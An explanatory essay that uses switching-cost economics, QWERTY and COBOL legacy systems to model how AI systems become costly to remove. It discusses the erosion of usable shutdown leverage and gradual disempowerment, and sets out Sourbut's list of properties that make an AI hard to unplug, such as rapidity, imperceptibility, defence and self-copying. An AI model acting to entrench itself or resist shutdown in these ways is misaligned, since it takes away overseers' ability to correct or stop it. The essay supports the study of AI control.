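# Switching costs and legacy-system lock-in as a model for AI entrenchment

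## What does it mean for AI to become too costly to remove?

AI entrenchment is the process by which an AI system becomes more costly to replace or remove the longer it stays in use. The idea draws on the economics of switching costs, which explains why customers stay with suppliers they might not choose again. It also draws on the experience of banks and governments that still run programs in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because replacing those programs is expensive and risky. Entrenchment also matters to researchers who study AI risk, because many plans for keeping AI safe assume that somebody can switch a system off if it misbehaves. That assumption weakens when an organisation can no longer work without the system.

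### An insurer and its claims line

Travelers, a large American insurer, handled 1.5 million claims in 2025, according to a Carrier Management (2026) report on a call between its chief executive and investment analysts. In January 2026 the company put an AI voice agent, which runs on OpenAI's models, on the phone line where customers first report a loss. The agent takes reports of damage to cars. It answers questions about the policy, gathers the details and files the claim, according to an OpenAI (2026) customer story. It does not decide what to pay. Travelers began in eight states and expanded nationwide within two months, and 85 to 90% of the customers who use the agent now finish filing through it.

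If Travelers wanted to stop using it, the company would face a *switching cost*, which is everything a customer would have to spend or lose to move to another product or system. In the economist Paul Klemperer's standard account, *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), such costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Travelers connected OpenAI's models to its claims systems, to the software that passes work between programs, and to internal tools. Any of these connections that work only with OpenAI's models are investments of this kind, and so is the staff's knowledge of how those models behave.

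*Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep a user with a system they would not choose if they were starting over. High switching costs alone do not amount to lock-in. If OpenAI's voice model remains the best one for the job, Travelers loses nothing by staying. Lock-in begins when a rival offers something better and the company stays anyway, because the costs of switching would cancel out the gain.

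Today's outcome may also depend on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and merits. Economists call this *path dependence*. Patrick Gee, who heads car and property claims at Travelers, said that OpenAI's real-time model stood out for its ability to perform on such calls. If another laboratory had reached that standard six months earlier, Travelers might have connected its claims systems to that laboratory's model and still be using it in 2035, even if OpenAI's had become better long before then. Klemperer describes the same pattern in whole markets where each buyer gains from choosing what others have chosen. In these markets, early events, including accidental ones, largely determine the long-run outcome.

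By 2035 the voice agent might have become a *legacy system*, an old system that an organisation still relies on and finds hard to change or replace. The difficulty would depend partly on the company's *fallback capacity*, meaning the trained people, written procedures and older tools it could use to do the work without AI. Travelers still has some fallback capacity. When it announced the agent in February 2026, it promised that customers could speak with a live specialist at any point. It also described a programme that trains call-centre employees for other roles, which keeps people who know claims inside the company but takes them off the phones.

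### Replacement and removal

The cost of getting rid of an AI system can depend greatly on whether that means replacement or removal. *Replacement* is exchanging the system for another AI that does the same work, while *removal* is taking AI out of the task altogether, so that people or ordinary software must do it.

For Travelers, replacement would mean putting another company's voice model behind the same telephone number. The claims database, the questions callers must answer and the rules on what a policy covers would all remain. Engineers would rewrite the connections, adjust the model's instructions and test for new kinds of error. The work would be substantial but finite, and most callers might never notice the change. Travelers already buys from a second AI supplier, Anthropic, whose assistants it is giving to 10,000 engineers and data scientists, according to Carrier Management.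 That contract does not provide a replacement voice agent, but it gives Travelers experience of working with more than one AI laboratory.

Removal would mean people answering the phones again. Spread evenly, 1.5 million claims a year is about 4,100 a day, but claims do not arrive evenly. A catastrophe can bring more than 100,000 in a matter of days, according to OpenAI. Suppose that many arrive over five days, all by telephone, and that each takes a person twenty minutes. The calls add up to some 33,000 hours, which is a full working week for about 950 people who do nothing else. Travelers, meanwhile, has cut its claim call-centre staff by a third and is merging four centres into two. (Most of that reduction must come from older automation, since the chief executive announced it a week or so after the voice agent went live.)

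The company could probably manage without the agent today, because the agent handles only the first report of car damage. An insurer that kept expanding its AI's role for another ten years might have AI take every report, assess the damage and approve the payment, and its last experienced claims handlers might have retired. It could still change AI suppliers over a few months, but without any AI it could not pay claims on time and would soon lose its customers and its licence.

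Klemperer's definition fits replacement better than removal because it concerns a move from one seller to another. A company that gives up AI has no new seller to move to. It must instead pay again for the ability it once had to do the work without AI. Low switching costs between AI suppliers are therefore poor evidence that a company is independent of AI, since one that changes supplier every year may need AI as badly as one that never changes.

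### The entrenchment thesis

According to the entrenchment thesis, these costs, especially the cost of removal, grow in steps. An organisation adopts AI because it helps, people build other things on it, and the alternatives decay. Eventually the organisation still has the formal power to switch the AI off, but using that power has become too expensive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, attributes AI adoption to competition, because firms that refuse to rely on AI fall behind firms that do. Adoption therefore doesn't require bad judgement by anyone. Travelers faces this kind of competition from Lemonade, a much younger insurer that relies on AI. Lemonade told its shareholders that it was already roughly level with incumbents, including Travelers, at a fraction of their size. It still lost about $35.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, according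 to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Logs Q1 Net Loss With Topline Growth* (2026), so the pressure it puts on older insurers comes partly from what it may achieve later.

Other work then comes to depend on the system. After a call, the Travelers assistant passes the customer to digital tools for uploading photographs, starting an appraisal, scheduling repairs and reserving a rental car, all of which start from the claim it has just filed. Elsewhere in the company, generative AI summarises property accounts for underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. In early results, handling time fell by 30%. Once managers set staffing and deadlines by the faster time, the old pace is too slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this self-reinforcing dependence, in which AI-run operations set the pace and keeping up with them takes more AI.

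The decay of alternatives is already partly visible in insurance. Claims adjusters investigate claims and settle what the insurer owes. American postings for junior adjusters have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs overall, according to research by the job sites Glassdoor and Indeed reported in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026). Employment in the claims-adjusting industry fell by about 21% in the year to May 2026. In Europe, Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs and cites AI as a reason (*Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs in Push to Adopt AI*, Claims Journal, 2026). Ergo, a German insurer that is part of Munich Re, aims to cut about 1,000 jobs, partly for the same reason.

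Postings for senior adjusters remain around 80% above their 2017 level, and nearly half of American carriers expect to add staff over the next year, so the trade does not appear to be vanishing. But insurers seem to want experienced staff while hiring fewer of the juniors who would eventually replace them, so a shortage would show up years after the cause. Fallback capacity, meaning the people who could take the work back, can also shrink relative to the workload without mass layoffs. Lemonade's premiums grew by 32% in a year, while its team is 6% smaller than at the end of 2022.

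For the last step, *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs, and predicts that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". This prediction is part of a wider worry, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, that people will slowly lose influence over their own institutions. The prediction concerns whole economies and armies, but the chain applies just as well to a single claims department.

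### Formal and usable leverage

*Formal leverage* is the legal and technical power to switch a system off. *Usable leverage* is the part of that power people would be willing to use, given the consequences. Under the thesis, usable leverage can shrink even if formal leverage stays intact.

Lawmakers have worked mostly on the formal kind and have made little progress. The legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop* (2026) and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Governments can also intervene without such a mechanism. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so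 it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July.

That order came three days after the public release of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, when few customers had probably built much on it. An identical order against a model that hospitals and insurers had used in their daily work for five years would have the same legal force but cause far more disruption. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that considers the harm a shutdown could cause.

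In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that relying on an off switch assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Entrenchment affects the third assumption. They argue that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it increasingly hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative.

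Sienicki and Sienicki treat the practical capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, though they do not specify its form. Four concern the act of stopping: locating the process, observing what it does, having the authority to halt it and being able to isolate its parts. The other two are how much important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists. A stop button makes isolation easier but does not change these last two factors, which determine how disruptive stopping the system would be. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the loss of control is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can all reduce the disruption.

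### What makes a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023) answers a question from British Foreign Office officials about whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. It lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: rapidity (it gains power faster than anyone can react), imperceptibility (nobody notices its growing power or harmful ends), robustness (no single intervention stops it), dependence (other things of value rely on it), defence (weapons, persuasion or legal protection shield it) and expansionism (it copies itself or grows). Each is a matter of degree, and enough of any one can make a system hard to switch off. Sourbut leaves aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown, and dependence in particular doesn't require that it does.

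He explains dependence with the phrase "too big to fail", which people use of a bank whose collapse would do great damage to others. A system becomes too big to fail by being useful on a large scale, so that other valued things come to depend on it and would be harmed by its removal. One of his footnotes traces the point back to early life on Earth. Oxygen killed almost everything alive when photosynthesis first released it, and most life now needs it. Ozone shields land animals from solar radiation, so modern species have developed very little capacity to withstand that radiation. The ozone case matches the third step of the entrenchment chain, in which a defence weakens because something else has made it unnecessary.

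According to Sourbut, dependence obstructs removal in two ways. The damage from unplugging a system makes whoever is deciding less willing to do it. It also gives people who might lose a livelihood, a necessity or merely a comfort a reason to oppose the decision. He considers this second effect perhaps more important, because it raises the question of who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. At the imagined insurer of 2035, opponents might include policyholders used to filing claims at midnight, repair shops that take their bookings from the claims system, and shareholders. They could oppose removal without believing the AI is safe, because they would rather someone else bear the losses that caution brings. Sourbut adds that people may defend AI systems out of attachment as much as economic need, and he sees large risks in letting the public regard these systems as friends or partners.

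### Three meanings of "prohibitively costly"

The phrase can mean that removal costs more than the organisation has to spend, more than the expected harm it would avoid, or more than any decision-maker will accept. In a hypothetical case, removing AI from claims would cost an insurer $300 million, the insurer can raise $100 million this year, and the system has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million, so removal would cost more than the insurer can raise and more than the harm it would avoid.

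If new evidence raises the chance to 5%, the expected harm becomes $500 million and removal is worth its price, but the insurer still cannot pay for it this year. Borrowing, or spreading the withdrawal over several years, might solve that. Now suppose the insurer has the money, but four-fifths of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Its own expected loss is then $100 million, and a board that counts only that loss will refuse to spend $300 million on removal, even though society as a whole would gain. A regulator could overrule the board, but it would have to answer for the unpaid claims, which would be visible to everyone, unlike the disaster avoided.

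Usable leverage depends on the last of the three meanings, because it is measured by how much loss people would actually accept to remove the AI. That amount varies with who decides, who bears the harm and how likely they believe the harm to be, rather than being fixed by the technology. A removal that every board and ministry rejects one year may seem acceptable to them the year after an accident.

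## What does economics say about choices that become hard to reverse?

Economists explain hard-to-reverse choices in two main ways. A technology may improve as more people adopt it, so later buyers choose what earlier buyers chose, even if their own tastes differ. Or a customer may invest so much in its current supplier that leaving would waste the investment. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims could face both problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

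### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall saw that where several firms' costs fall as they grow, one of them eventually takes the market, but he could not determine which. W. Brian Arthur argued that chance can determine which firm wins. He set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published his argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

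Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each must choose immediately because its old equipment has just worn out, and each keeps what it chooses. Half the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. An observer cannot predict the order in which they arrive. Each adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects taste, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters of the same technology (nA or nB), because designs improve with use.

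| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

R adopters prefer A, so aR is larger than bR, and S adopters prefer B, so bS is larger than aS. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its payoff for an R adopter and s to its payoff for an S adopter, where r and s are positive. An S adopter chooses A over B once aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB, which happens when A's lead, nA − nB, is greater than (bS − aS)/s. This threshold is the strength of the adopter's natural preference divided by the value of one earlier adopter. Likewise, an R adopter chooses B over A once B's lead is greater than (aR − bR)/r.

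Between the two thresholds each type follows its own taste, so A's lead rises by one when an R adopter arrives and falls by one when an S adopter arrives. Each type is equally likely to arrive, so the lead is a *random walk*, a quantity that moves up or down with equal chance at each step. The thresholds are *absorbing barriers*, which the walk can reach but never leave. Once A's lead passes the upper one, S adopters also choose A, and every newcomer widens the lead. A random walk between two fixed barriers reaches one of them with probability one, so eventually every later adopter will choose the same technology, though nobody can say in advance which it will be.

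Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its payoff, and each adopter's preferred technology starts 9.5 units ahead. When A leads by nine adopters, an S adopter, who prefers B, still does half a unit better with B. When A leads by ten, the S adopter does half a unit better with A, and the market locks in. The same holds for a lead of ten by B. The average length of such a walk is the product of its starting distances from these two barriers, so lock-in takes 10 × 10 = 100 adoptions on average. A lead of ten after 100 adoptions is a split of only 55 to 45. Individual runs vary widely, and about one in ten is still undecided after 200 adoptions.

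Early luck matters a lot. A starts with an even chance of winning, but a lucky lead of three raises that to 65%. Stronger feedback also brings lock-in sooner. If each earlier adopter added two units instead of one, a lead of five would cause lock-in, after an average of 25 adoptions.

None of this happens if payoffs stay constant or fall as adoption grows. Arthur showed that the early accidents then average out, and the two technologies in his model each end up with about half the market. Hydroelectric power is an example of falling payoffs, because it gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites.

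A version with only one type of adopter shows how an inferior technology can win and why the result gets harder to correct. Suppose A is worth 10 units to the first adopter and B is worth 8. Each adoption of a technology raises its value to the next adopter, by 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Everyone chooses A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 if everyone had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 units would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B. The 101st adopter would need more than 12, and the 201st more than 22. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies cannot shift a market once it has locked in.

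His assumptions are strict. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and payoffs depend on past adopters but not on future ones. If the gains from adoption eventually run out, A and B may share the market. Lock-in can be stronger if people form expectations, because believing that A will win gives them a reason to choose A.

Arthur thought the most common real case fitted none of his formal versions. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions. By the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways.

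### Switching costs and network effects

In Arthur's model, the market locks in because newcomers keep making the same choice, and no adopter ever changes technology. The theory of switching costs instead deals with a user who already has a system and is deciding whether to leave it.

The basic rule is that a user stays until a rival is better by more than the switching cost. If an insurer's current AI system is worth $10 million over the life of a contract, and switching would cost $3 million, the insurer will switch only to a rival worth more than $13 million. It would turn down a rival worth $12 million, even though it would choose that rival if it were starting afresh.

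Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish several kinds of switching cost. A learning cost arises only once for each product, so someone who has learned two programs can switch between them without incurring it again. A transactional cost, such as the cost of returning rented equipment and renting from another firm, recurs with every switch. A contractual cost, such as the loss of an airline's loyalty points, is a loss to the customer but uses up none of society's resources. Some costs are psychological, because people come to prefer what they have already chosen. An insurer that keeps two AI suppliers has already done much of the learning needed to switch between them, but it would still have to test the new connections each time it moved a task.

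Few studies estimate the size of these costs. Shum found in 1999 that households behaved as though changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Kim and colleagues estimated the cost of switching banks in Norway at about 4% of the customer's loan. Farrell and Klemperer, who report both results, point out that such studies assume customers ignore the future effects of their choices.

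Suppliers do think about those future effects, so they charge low prices early and high prices later. In the simplest model, two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer k. In the second period the rival cannot charge less than c₂ without making a loss, so the current supplier can charge almost c₂ + k and keep the customer. Both suppliers know this from the start, so they compete for the first sale until the price falls to c₁ − k.

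If the supplier's cost is $10 million in each period and the customer's switching cost is $3 million, the customer pays $7 million in the first period and almost $13 million in the second. The total is $20 million, the same as it would be without switching costs. The switching cost determines both prices even though the customer never switches. A cheap first contract is therefore poor evidence of what an AI supplier will charge on renewal.

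In practice customers usually do worse than this. In Klemperer's example, a printer sells below cost but needs expensive ink, so people buy too good a printer and then use it too little. In most models, switching costs raise suppliers' profits overall, partly because firms concentrate on their own captive customers and make less effort to win over their rivals' customers.

A switching cost ties a customer's purchase today to the same customer's earlier purchases, while a network effect makes a product more valuable to one user because others use it. The effect is direct for telephones, since each new subscriber is someone to call, and indirect for computers, where more users attract more software. An insurer that was its AI supplier's only customer could still face heavy switching costs, but it would get no network benefit.

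Where both forces are present, a rise in switching costs can either tip a shared market towards one firm or keep it shared, depending on how high those costs already are. Chen (2009), in *Switching Costs in Network Industries*, computed how two rival firms would set prices over time. When switching costs are low, raising them can tip the market, because a lead in customers lasts longer and is therefore more worth competing for. If they are already high, a further rise can keep the market shared, because the larger firm would rather charge its existing customers more than cut prices to win new ones.

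### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of supposed lock-in. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873 to stop his typewriter's keys from jamming. Remington's factory made about 1,000 machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The Dvorak keyboard, a 1932 rival reputed to be 35% faster, never displaced it.

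Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, brought the QWERTY story into economics in 1985. He argued that the layout got ahead through small accidents, including a prominent typing contest whose winner happened to use it, and stayed ahead although it was worse. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* lists the three conditions he thought responsible: machines and typists' training had to fit together, the layout became more useful as more people used it, and investment in training was almost impossible to reverse. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a critique of the story, quotes David's strongest claim, that competition pushed the industry into standardising too early and on the wrong system.

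Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this account in 1990. They considered the evidence for Dvorak's superiority mixed and weak, and thought any advantage might be only a few per cent. A trained typist could sensibly decline to retrain for so little. They also argued that QWERTY had won against vigorous competition in the market and in typing contests, so it had presumably suited the typists of the day.

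Farrell and Klemperer point out that new typists have no old habits to unlearn. Suppose QWERTY is 5% slower than Dvorak and a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing. Learning Dvorak would then be worth about 1% of earnings. If new typists still choose QWERTY, either using the common layout is worth at least that much to them or QWERTY is not really worse. The first explanation would mean that the network effect is fairly strong, even though it looks weak because most people type on their own keyboard or their employer's.

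Liebowitz and Margolis see no market failure if QWERTY won before anyone had invented a better layout. Klemperer replies that people in the 1800s could have expected a better keyboard eventually, but it is hard to see what would have persuaded typists to wait. The market was probably a poor test of whether waiting was worthwhile, whichever layout is faster.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees, by how much goes wrong. An insurer's choice of AI supplier can illustrate each.

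First-degree path dependence means only that the past affects the present. The insurer chose a good supplier in 2026, built its systems around that supplier and is still content in 2035. The earlier choice explains why the insurer uses this supplier, but the insurer has lost nothing by it.

Second-degree path dependence occurs when a choice is sensible at the time but regretted later. The insurer chose well given what it knew, but a rival later pulled ahead for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and switching would now cost more than it would gain.

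Third-degree path dependence requires a missed opportunity. People could have known that the other supplier was the better choice and secured it through some workable arrangement, such as an agreement among insurers to adopt it together, but they failed to do so. Only this third degree implies an avoidable error, because someone could have done better with the knowledge and means available. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but they think the third depends on implausible assumptions.

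Their scheme helps in judging whether a market has failed, but is less useful to someone who needs to switch a system off. An insurer in the second-degree case has made no mistake, yet leaving the system costs it as much as if it had made one. Entrenchment could therefore weaken people's control over AI even if every organisation chose well at every step.

Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that markets can coordinate their way out of an inferior technology. A small number of users can bargain with one another, and when there are many users, a firm with a better product can profit from getting them to move together. Firms also have reasons to make their products work with those of rivals, so that people can benefit from a large network without all choosing the same technology. Spulber notes that the European Commission expected Microsoft's media player to dominate, but Adobe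 Flash and Apple's iTunes gained ground.

Farrell and Klemperer are less optimistic, because coordination is difficult when users want different outcomes, and contracts that take effect only if enough other people join are rare. Large firms may also gain from keeping their products incompatible. Spulber's argument deals mainly with network effects. Even if all American insurers agreed to change AI supplier, each would still have to rewrite its software connections and retrain its staff.

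### Measuring lock-in in government mainframes

In his working paper *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), Shane Greenstein looked for evidence of lock-in among the US government's purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the period. He compared federal inventories from different years to work out which offices had acquired which machines between 1972 and 1983. He left out offices that already had systems from more than one maker, so each remaining office had at most one existing supplier. His main sample contains 559 acquisitions.

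Offices with a single supplier went back to it 84% of the time if it was Honeywell, 73% if it was Univac, 60% for Burroughs, 56% for IBM and 46% for Control Data. But an office might return to the same maker simply because its machines suited the work, so Greenstein used a multinomial logit, a statistical model of how different factors change the odds of choosing each option. He allowed for the size of the new computer, the kind of work it would do, the branch of government and the range of models each maker offered.

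For makers other than IBM, already having a system on site multiplied the odds of winning the next order by about 18. A maker with a 20% chance of winning at an office with none of its systems would have had roughly an 82% chance at an office that already used one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to just over 50.

Once Greenstein accounted for whether an office already had a maker's system, the value and capacity of that maker's machines there did little to predict the office's next choice. One explanation he offers is that most switching costs were one-off, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. The odds of staying with a maker even fell by about a sixth for each year of age of the office's newest system, although this effect was not statistically significant in a larger sample of 613 acquisitions. These results fit a switching cost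 that arises early and then levels off better than they fit the entrenchment thesis, which requires a cost that keeps growing.

IBM's record shows more clearly what made switching hard. In the early 1960s many agencies had bought its 1400 series, whose programs were hard to move to IBM's later 360 and 370 families. IBM had no incumbent advantage at offices without a 360 or 370. Offices that had one could upgrade to a compatible machine, and they returned to IBM about as readily as other offices returned to their own suppliers. Since the supplier was the same in both cases, the difference suggests that offices were protecting their software more than their relationship with IBM. Greenstein's 1993 article, the published version of the study, describes this as possibly the first econometric measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

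The 18-fold figure is not a pure measure of switching costs. Greenstein warns that it may include satisfaction with a supplier that his variables failed to capture. Government rules, on the other hand, could have lowered it. Agencies complained that the General Services Administration, which oversaw federal purchasing, ignored the cost of converting programs when it compared bids. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, treat this as a trade-off. Ignoring conversion costs can lead to expensive switches, but it also encourages the incumbent to bid lower by removing its advantage.

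Mainframe buyers had some control over how dependent they became on a vendor. In *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (1997), Greenstein found that operating systems and application software were the main sources of switching costs. Buyers who looked ahead understood that their everyday programming and maintenance practices would affect the cost of switching vendors years later.

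Evidence from private companies suggests that suppliers are not the main obstacle to switching. Some large computer users moved much earlier than others from mainframes to client/server systems, in which smaller networked machines share the processing. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied data covering more than half of the large-scale users in the United States and rejected supplier lock-in as an explanation for the differences. They focused on *co-invention*, the work users must do to fit a new technology to their own organisation. A supplier cannot remove this work by offering better terms, and the work may be substantial even when every product on the market is compatible.

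### From theory to evidence

If the theory applies to AI, we would expect organisations to keep suppliers they would no longer choose and to pay more on renewal than new customers pay. We would also expect small early leads to last wherever an AI product improves with adoption. The models don't establish how long any of this would take. Arthur's model counts adoptions, and a hundred of them could take a week or twenty years. Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model treats the switching cost as fixed, whereas the entrenchment thesis is about how that cost grows.

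In the pricing model, the rival's offer limits what the current supplier can charge. If the only alternative is to remove the AI, there is no rival offer, and the most an organisation would pay is the difference between what the work is worth with AI and without it. That difference grows if the people who could do the work have left. Whether it grows in practice, and how fast, depends on what organisations do over decades. The longest record of this in computing comes from old business software, such as COBOL systems.

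## Why are decades-old COBOL systems still running?

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, was the first high-level language that businesses adopted widely. In a high-level language, programmers write instructions fairly close to ordinary English, and another program turns them into machine code. COBOL suits payrolls, bank ledgers and tax accounts because it does exact decimal arithmetic and processes long files of similar records quickly. Banks and governments wrote much of their basic software in it from the 1960s onwards, mostly for mainframes, and many still run those programs.

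### What the programs do overnight

A core banking system keeps the official record of customers' accounts. Customers pay by card or phone at any hour, but older systems do much of the bookkeeping at night, processing the day's transactions in one batch. Typically one program sorts the transactions by account and another updates the balances in a master file. Later programs charge fees, add interest, prepare statements and send files to other banks. Each program depends on the output of the one before, so an overnight failure can leave the bank without correct balances when it opens.

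The Individual Master File (IMF), which holds individual taxpayers' accounts, works in much the same way. The IRS (2026), the US tax agency, describes it in a privacy assessment as a collection of batch programs that no user works with directly. The programs take in tax submissions, prepare them, post them to taxpayers' accounts overnight and analyse the results. Their output includes refund data, notices and files for other systems.

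The IRS's Individual Master File (IMF) began operating in 1970, according to *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IMF's code is partly COBOL and partly assembly, a lower-level kind of language whose programs may run on only one type of computer. The most complex programs are in assembly, so the IMF is an example of old software in general more than of COBOL.

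### How much COBOL is there?

Articles about COBOL often put the total at 220 billion lines of code. In *5,000,000,000 per Year*, Bray (2004) reports hearing that number from the head of a company that converted old systems, who credited the research firm Gartner. Later writers disagree about where it came from. The Stack credits Reuters in 2017, Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* credits Gartner in the 1990s, and COBOLworx's *HackaDay on "The Inevitable Return of COBOL"* credits Micro Focus, a company that sells COBOL tools.

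The 220 billion figure most likely comes from a 1997 survey by DataPro, which Gartner bought that year. According to a story reposted in *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (Figueroa, 2021), DataPro questioned 421 companies and scaled their answers up to the whole world, which gave a total of 200 billion lines. Bray also heard that programmers were adding five billion lines a year. If both of his numbers had been right and organisations weren't retiring old code, the total would have reached 300 billion by 2020, but writers kept repeating 220 billion.

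Micro Focus' *How much COBOL is really out there* (2024) gives a newer and far higher estimate of 775 to 850 billion lines, based on a survey of 1,104 people in 49 countries. The company adjusted the answers for respondents' confidence, then weighted them by its own market estimates. The Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, estimated 250 billion, less than a third as much.

Figures for particular systems are easier to believe. The system that has processed American student aid applications since 1973 contains about one million lines, according to Fortune (2023). *COBOL MAINFRAME 2024* (2024), a set of slides from the Dutch research institute CWI, reports that people at a meeting there estimated they were responsible for 1.5 billion lines in total. The world total is therefore probably many billions, but none of the published totals is reliable enough to show whether it is growing or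 shrinking. Line counts are also a poor guide to the cost of replacement, which depends more on how well people understand the code and what else relies on it.

### What makes the old programs hard to replace

An old program may be the only complete record of the rules it applies. Over the decades a legislature changes the tax code, or a bank introduces and withdraws products, and programmers write each change into the software. The people who asked for the changes eventually leave. To write a replacement, somebody must read the old code and work out what it does. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* includes this work under the names "logic harvesting" and "logic extraction".

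The old system's behaviour then becomes the specification for the new one. The IRS has rewritten two of the IMF's most complex programs in Java, a modern language, as the Individual Tax Processing Engine. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, explains that the new engine's output had to match the old system's. Some mismatches came from mistakes in the new code, and others from faulty logic or data in the IMF itself. The IRS could still accept a mismatch if tests showed that it did not harm the systems that used the output.

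Those other systems also make the IMF hard to replace. It exchanges files with more than two dozen systems and agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. Virtually all the IRS's applications depend on its output, directly or indirectly, so a list of direct exchanges understates the dependence. Some connections are informal. The database intended to succeed the IMF reads the IMF's files directly from the mainframe, and the IRS notes that there is no formal process for sending them. TIGTA could not determine which modernisation projects would suffer if the new engine were late, because the agency's strategic plan did not name them.

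Data formats also cause trouble. COBOL files often store each item at a fixed position in a record, and only the program specifies what each position means. The year-2000 problem arose partly because programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits. A program can also run for decades on slightly inconsistent data because its programmers allowed for the inconsistencies. At the IRS, some format differences were harmless in the IMF but stopped the new engine from producing matching results.

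The people who understand these systems are retiring. The Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems, according to Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director. The same shortage delays replacement, because the people building a new system need help from people who know the old one. The federal personnel agency delayed two milestones by a year while replacing a financial system, partly because too few of its staff knew the old system well. Recruiting is hard because software engineers see little career benefit in learning old technology, according to Gartner's *How to Attract and Retain COBOL and Other Legacy Skill Sets* (2024). At the IRS, new employees are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages, and the employees who know them are already eligible to retire.

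Even a finished replacement needs a parallel run, in which both systems process the same work and staff compare the results. The IRS planned to do this from April to December 2024 and switch to the new engine in January 2025. The engine was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before the parallel run began. It could not do so in time, so the IRS started the run anyway and kept fixing defects during it. The agency had to maintain the IMF as a fallback and find enough mainframe capacity for both systems. In earlier tests, the new engine took 4.6 hours to do work it had to finish in three, until engineers doubled the number of mainframe partitions it used.

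The parallel run would also have missed the peak of the filing season, when a failure would do the most damage. The IRS therefore postponed the switch until the summer of 2025. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* reported that the delay could cost up to that amount. Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, worried that a failed launch would pull staff from the agency's other modernisation projects.

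Finally, upkeep takes most of the IT budget. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT and typically report that about 80% goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes recent purchases, so it overstates the cost of legacy systems alone. More money does not always bring faster progress, either. In fiscal 2024, when Congress had given the IRS billions of dollars for modernisation, the agency spent $267 million of the $338 million planned for replacing the IMF. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that the agency blamed contract changes, unused labour and spending that was delayed until the next year.

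### The federal government's oldest systems

GAO asked 24 federal agencies which of their old systems most needed modernising, and they named 65. Its report *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) scored these on age, cost, security risk and other attributes and picked out the ten worst, which were between about 8 and 51 years old. The ten cost about $337 million a year in total to run, and three had no documented modernisation plan.

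GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) reports that agencies had finished modernising three of the ten by February 2025. They expected to complete four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last. The report also repeated the exercise with 69 systems and named eleven, aged 23 to 60 years. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven run with known security weaknesses. Only three had complete modernisation plans, and the Defense and Energy departments had no plan for theirs.

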